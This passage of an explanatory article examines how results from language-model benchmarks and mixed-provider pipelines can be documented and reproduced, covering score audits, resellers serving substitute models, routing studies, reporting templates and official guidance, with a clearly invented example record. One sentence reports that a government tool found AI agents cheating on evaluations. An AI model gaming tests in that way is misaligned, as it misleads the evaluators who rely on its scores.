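Agreement between scores is harder to check, because 98.2 percent of the pairs had only one reporter. The researchers could compare scores from different organisations in 181 cases, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than the 5 percent threshold. One entry, for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, had a score of 20.9 percent from Hugging Face and 61.8 percent from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, and Reuel and colleagues don't state which size each organisation tested, so both scores may be correct but belong to different models listed under the same name.

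### Papers that may name the wrong model

The model name in a paper can also be wrong without its authors' knowledge. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to well-known models without documenting where they send the requests. Researchers often use them because the official services are expensive or unavailable in their country. Of 92 projects that called hosted models, drawn from two 2024 conferences, 21 used at least one reseller. A wider search found 17 resellers in the code of 187 papers.

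The team tested 24 endpoints, covering eight models on each of three of the resellers. The answers from 11 endpoints (46 percent) matched a different model from the one advertised. On two resellers, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In trials with known models, the method wrongly flagged a correctly labeled endpoint only 3 percent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the experiments in any of the 187 papers, and a reseller may have served the right model when the authors used it, so the audit doesn't show that any particular result is wrong. The researchers identified the resellers from web addresses in the papers' code repositories. Someone reading only the paper would have seen just the name of a well-known model, so releasing code is useful even if it no longer runs.

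### The closest audit to a test of mixing

None of these audits reports separate results for mixed pipelines. In the software engineering study, 43 of the 85 papers compared several models, but the researchers did not record whether any paper combined them in one system. Outsiders often can't identify mixed systems from public records. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that several coding agents let users choose among models but don't record which one wrote the code.

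The closest study to an audit of mixed-provider pipelines is *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which retested published routers under the same conditions. This was a useful check because, as *The Routing Plateau* (2026) explains, researchers usually test a new router on one benchmark, with their own set-up and few competing routers. One part of the study used 13 flagship models from eight providers on ten datasets. Several routers, including OpenRouter's commercial one, did not beat the best single model.

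The researchers chose that single model after seeing the results, which gave it an advantage. A later paper, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), summarises the evidence more favourably, putting the best routers a few points ahead of the best single model. Neither paper tests whether the routers' original scores can be reproduced, since the retest used different models and questions. The routers also send each whole question to one model, so the results don't apply directly to a pipeline that divides a question among several models.

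The method would be hard to extend to such pipelines. Li and colleagues saved about 160,000 answers from the 13 models, at a cost of roughly $2,770. Other researchers can use these answers to test a new router even after the models are withdrawn, because a router only has to pick one of 13 saved answers to each question. In a pipeline with a planner, a searcher and a writer, each stage's input depends on the models used in earlier stages. Saving every path through 13 models, with one call per stage, would take 13 + 13² + 13³, or 2,379, calls per question. An auditor could save only the paths that a paper compares, but would have to do so while all the models were still available.

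## What a report on a mixed pipeline should contain

Many of the omissions that stopped auditors, such as a missing prompt or an unnamed model version, would have taken the original researchers only minutes to fix. Several groups have proposed lists of what to report, which cover most of what a reader needs to know about a single-model system. A mixed pipeline also needs a separate record for each role, because its models can have different hosts, settings and retirement dates.

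The amount of detail should also depend on the claim. A team that reports only what its pipeline scored on a certain date can give less detail than a team that wants others to rerun the pipeline. A team that credits a higher score to mixing providers also needs control experiments.

### ReproEvalCard's ten fields

Pattnayak and Bhatia designed ReproEvalCard for authors to fill in and reviewers to check. The last column shows how many entries each field would need for the invented pipeline with a planner, a searcher, a writer and a judge model.

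| Field | Contents | Entries needed |
|---|---|---|
| System type | For example, agent or prompt chain | 1 |
| Base model | Name, version and decoding settings | 3 |
| Generation prompts | Templates or instructions | 3 |
| Evaluation prompts | Prompts or criteria for grading | 1 |
| Judge configuration | Model, version and decision procedure | 1 |
| Retrieval set-up | Source, processing and snapshot of the documents | 1 |
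| Tools and APIs | Interfaces and working environment | 1 |
| Intermediate traces | Plans, tool calls and search results | 3 |
| Evaluation protocol | Metrics, averaging and scoring procedure | 1 |
| Randomness controls | Seeds, sampling strategy and number of runs | 3 for seeds, 1 for runs |

The single base-model field isn't enough for this pipeline. An author who entered only the planner's model would appear to have completed the field, although another model makes most of the calls. Listing all three models would be better, but the field has no place to record which model did which job, who hosted it or how often a fallback replaced it. The simplest fix is to give every other role its own field, as the judge model already has.

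Pattnayak and Bhatia also score papers by counting how many of eight artifacts they report in full. The eight include the judge's configuration but not the base model, so a paper could score 8 out of 8 without naming any of the models that did the task. They acknowledge that even a complete card can't make a result reproducible for readers without access to a proprietary model.

### Evaluation Cards

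Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards mainly for people who read scores. Software fills in most of each card from existing collections of results, benchmark descriptions and model details, because developers have rarely adopted forms they must complete by hand. The default view, for policymakers and other non-specialists, has plain-language notes such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Researchers can open another view that lists the missing settings.

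Each card has four signals:

- **Reproducibility** flags a missing temperature or output limit. For agentic benchmarks, it also flags a missing harness, evaluation plan or set of limits.
- **Completeness** is the share of 28 fields that have an entry. The median benchmark has 10.7 percent.
- **Provenance** shows whether the model's developer or an outsider reported the score, and lists known risks of the benchmark.
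- **Comparability** flags scores for the same model and benchmark that differ by more than 5 percent, and lists the settings that differ.

The cards have no grades or pass marks. Reuel and colleagues want readers to see the gaps and decide for themselves whether they matter.

The 5 percent threshold is the same for every benchmark, regardless of how much scores vary by chance. If it means five percentage points, two equally good systems that score about 75 percent on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions would differ by more than that about a quarter of the time, by the unpaired calculation. On a benchmark with 5,000 questions, a three-point gap would be about 3.5 standard errors but would not be flagged.

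Evaluation Cards describe benchmarks much more precisely than systems. They trace a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" through five levels to the accuracy on one part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis, but they identify the model only by a single name. A mixed pipeline would have to be listed under either an invented name, which would not identify its parts, or the name of one of its models, which would be misleading.

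The software also groups different names for the same model, such as `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613`. This makes scores easier to find, but the undated name may have pointed to a different snapshot on the day of the test, so a pipeline's record should keep the exact model name from each request.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the guide is voluntary and is for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the guide recommends confidence intervals or standard errors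 and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark measures.

According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, NIST recommends documenting the settings and considering whether to publish results for each question as well as totals. NIST treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. In November, NIST released a newer draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but it concerns a different kind of study, which measures how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

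The United States also works on guidance with eight other countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and recommends that outside evaluators record the model version, the company serving the model, the version of the evaluation code and all relevant settings. It also recommends that they keep separate logs of the model's work and the judge's grading, and label each log as a debugging, development or final run. The labels would help a reader find out whether a team had picked its best attempt.

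The network's guidance does not cover agents or the interpretation of results, although it says many of the practices apply to agents too. Most mixed pipelines therefore fall partly outside it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian government department ISED, is broader. It adds the purpose of the test and any conflicts of interest to the minimum. It also notes that complex systems can require a lot of configuration detail, but does not provide a form for recording it.

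### One record for each role

The example record below is invented, including its model names and figures. The team ran a 500-question benchmark five times. Calls, tokens and costs are averages per run.

| | Planner | Searcher | Writer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested name | `alpha-latest` | `delta-70b` | `beta-2026-08-01` | `gamma-2026-06-20` |
| Returned name | `alpha-2026-10-14` | `delta-70b` | `beta-2026-08-01`, or `alpha-2026-10-14` after fallback | `gamma-2026-06-20` |
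| Snapshot or weight hash | `alpha-2026-10-14` | `9f3c1e`, according to the host | `beta-2026-08-01` | `gamma-2026-06-20` |
| Host | Provider A | Host D | Provider B | Provider C |
| Gateway | None | Gateway G, pinned to Host D | None | None |
| Dates in 2026 | 12–14 November | 12–14 November | 12–14 November | 16 November |
| Temperature | Not adjustable | 1.0 | Default, value not visible | 0 |
| Reasoning level | High | Off | Medium | Low |
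| Output limit, tokens | 16,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompt version | `plan-v7` | `search-v12` | `write-v4` | `grade-v3` |
| Fallback rule | None | None | `alpha-latest` after a refusal | None |
| Fallback share | 0 | 0 | 4 percent | 0 |
| Calls | 500 | 3,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Input tokens, millions | 0.5 | 24 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Output tokens, millions | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Cost | $7.00 | $6.90 | $25.00 | $1.70 |

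A weight hash is a short code calculated from a model's files. Changing even one parameter changes the code, so two teams can use it to check that they have the same weights. Here the team had to rely on what the host told them. The closed models have no public files, so the record can contain only their snapshot names.

One run cost $40.60. The searcher made two thirds of the calls but accounted for only 17 percent of the cost. The writer refused about 20 questions per run, and provider A's model answered them instead. Those answers could change the score by up to four points, so the team should also report how many were correct.

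"Not adjustable" and "not visible" are better entries than a blank, which could also mean that the team forgot to record the setting.

| Entry | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Role | A cheap default model did most of the work under a flagship model's name |
| Requested and returned names | An alias or redirect led to a different model |
| Snapshot or weight hash | Two runs used different weights |
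| Host | The host used a compressed copy or a faulty template |
| Gateway | The mix of hosts changed between runs |
| Dates | The service changed between two tests |
| Sampling, reasoning and output limit | Defaults differed, or the host cut answers short |
| Prompt version | A new prompt, not a new model, raised the score |
| Fallback rule and share | The score includes another model's answers |
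| Calls, tokens and cost | One system had a larger budget or lost its cache savings |

### Items for the whole run

For the pipeline as a whole, a report should include the resolved configuration, which is the file that results after the program has filled in every placeholder and default. It is more useful than the original file, which may contain only `PLANNER_MODEL` where a reader needs the model's name.

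| Item | In the invented example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Harness version | Code version `4e1b7c` | The tools or stopping rules changed |
| Resolved configuration | Full file, with passwords removed | A setting on one machine selected another model |
| Traces | Every prompt, reply and web page | The searcher failed, or found the benchmark's answers online |
| Judge | Record above, rubric, and agreement with people on 92 of 100 answers | The grading was too lenient or favoured one system |
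| Number of runs | 5, all reported | The team published only its best run |
| Interval | 73.2 to 75.2 percent | Chance could explain a lead |
| Single-model baselines | Best version averaged 73.1 percent | The second provider did not cause the gain |

Traces can reveal problems long after a test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating by agents and found examples, which it could not have done with scores alone.

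### A dated observation

The most modest claim is that a particular system got a particular score at a particular time. In the example, the team could write that its pipeline averaged 74.2 percent on these 500 questions on 12–14 November 2026. It would need to give the benchmark's version, the scoring rule, the judge, the number of runs, and the model name requested and the name returned for each role. It would also need to give the fallback share. Without it, readers wouldn't know which models had produced the score.

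A team can report the score its pipeline reached from a single run, even if the models have since been withdrawn and the prompts are secret. But it can't claim on that basis that someone else would get the same score, or explain why its score is higher than another team's.

### A result others can rerun

To make this claim, the team must also provide the harness, the resolved configuration, the prompts, the tools and the saved documents, or a way to obtain them. The models must still be available, so the claim expires on the earliest retirement date of any model in the pipeline.

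Other researchers also need to know what counts as the same result. Suppose the five runs scored 73.0, 74.6, 75.2, 73.8 and 74.4 percent. Their average is 74.2 and their standard deviation, s, is 0.84. For n runs, the range in which one new run should fall 95 percent of the time is:

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier t, which is 2.78 for five runs, allows for the uncertainty in s. The range is 71.7 to 76.7 percent. The interval in the table, 73.2 to 75.2 percent, is narrower because it describes the uncertainty in the average. A rerun that scored 72.5 percent would be outside that interval but consistent with the original runs.

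Neither range covers a new set of questions. For that, the usual formula gives a range of about 3.8 points either side of the average with 500 questions. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74 to 89 percent. NIST studied 22 models on three benchmarks and found that a more elaborate statistical model often measures such uncertainty more precisely. Whichever method a team uses, it should state whether the interval is for new runs, new questions or both.

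### A comparison that identifies a cause

A team that claims mixing providers raised its score should at least compare the mixed pipeline with every single-model version of it. It should use the same harness, questions and judge for every version, keep budgets comparable, and alternate runs between versions. It should also publish each version's result on every question so that others can run a paired test.

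A team should also choose the best combination on different questions from those used for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70 to 80 percent of a benchmark for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. If the team in the example had kept 125 of its 500 questions for the final score, the standard error from the choice of questions would have doubled. The network says the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentage, so a team with a small benchmark should probably reserve a larger share for the final score.

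In the example, the best single-model version had `alpha` in all three working roles and averaged 73.1 percent over five runs. The mixed pipeline averaged 1.1 points more. If both versions vary equally between runs, the 95 percent interval for the difference is −0.1 to 2.3 points, so the team can't rule out chance. The fallback answers could also account for more than the whole difference.

The evidence on cost is much clearer. With the same number of tokens, the all-`alpha` version would cost $142.70 per run, about 3.5 times as much as the mixed one. The team could reasonably report that mixing cut the cost, but not that it improved accuracy.

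A good comparison is still informative after providers retire its models, because readers can check the design and reanalyse the published results even though nobody can rerun it. A pipeline that anyone can rerun may have no control, and therefore provide no evidence about why it scored well.

### Objections to fuller reporting

The strongest practical objection to repeated runs is their cost. Five runs of the mixed pipeline cost $203, and five of the all-`alpha` version would cost another $713.50. The NIST draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, however, argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because an agent with 70 percent accuracy may fail on the same tasks every time or on different ones, and a single run can't show which. They ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models.

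NIST's position seems more workable for small teams if they limit their claims. A team that can afford only one run can still publish a complete record, since most of the entries are already in the service's responses. The network does not specify which items evaluators with little money should prioritise. The names, dates and settings are a sensible place to start because they are very easy to save and may be impossible to recover later.

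Companies may also want to protect their prompts and methods. They can add secret random characters to each prompt and publish a hash of the result. The added characters prevent anyone from identifying a short prompt by guessing. If the company later shows the prompt and the characters to an auditor, the auditor can check them against the hash to confirm that the company hasn't substituted a different prompt. The public still can't rerun the test. A company that also hides its models' names can claim only that its product got a certain score on a certain date.

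Publishing private test questions can ruin the benchmark. ISED recommends withholding a large proportion of the questions and explaining how the evaluators created and checked them. Evaluators can still publish the result for each numbered question without its text, which is enough for a paired test. Questions are harder to keep secret in a mixed pipeline. In the example, providers A, B and C, Host D and Gateway G all receive text from the test, and any of them could keep a copy. The evaluator should check and report the retention terms of all five.

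Traces raise a similar problem when they contain customers' files or personal details. A team can publish a reduced trace with only the role, returned model name, time, token counts and errors for each call. That would still reveal redirects, fallbacks and most cut-off answers, but not whether the searcher had misread a page, so someone outside the team should be able to inspect the full version. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the system's developers.

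Even a careful user usually can't see some details, such as a closed service's hidden instructions and numerical precision. The network recommends comparing a small set of results with published scores before the main test and investigating large differences. This can catch a seriously faulty service, but not a subtle change. Asking the same test questions before and after the benchmark would help detect a change during the run. Only the provider could give the cause of that change, for example by including a serving-version code in every response.

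### What can survive a model's retirement

Storing each stage's outputs is the cheapest way to protect a mixed pipeline's results. Another team that has the writer's answers and the reference answers can replace the judge for $1.70 per run. If it also has the searcher's results, it can test a new writer without paying to rerun the earlier stages. However, stored outputs can't show how the old planner would respond to a new question or how the old searcher would respond to a new plan.

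An open-weight reference version would let people continue to run the whole pipeline. The team would replace each closed model with an archived open-weight one, use saved web pages and publish that version's score alongside the main score. Suppose the reference version scored 61 percent in 2026. If it still scores 61 in 2028 but the main pipeline, with newer closed models, has fallen from 74 to 68, a fault in the shared code is unlikely to have caused the drop. The reference version can't be used to confirm the original 74 percent, and a design that works well with one set of models may work badly with the other.

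A third party can confirm the score while all the models are still available, as ARC Prize did for Poetiq. ISED considers impartial organisations well suited to holding private test questions and running the tests. A company can then prove its result to an outsider without publishing its questions or prompts. The verified score still applies only to the date of the test, but it is more trustworthy than one the company measured itself.

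Longer access to old snapshots would help more directly, but a mixed pipeline needs it from every provider. If provider A kept the planner model available until 2029 but provider B retired the writer model in 2027, nobody could run the original pipeline after 2027. A common minimum period across providers would therefore help mixed pipelines more than a very long period from one provider.
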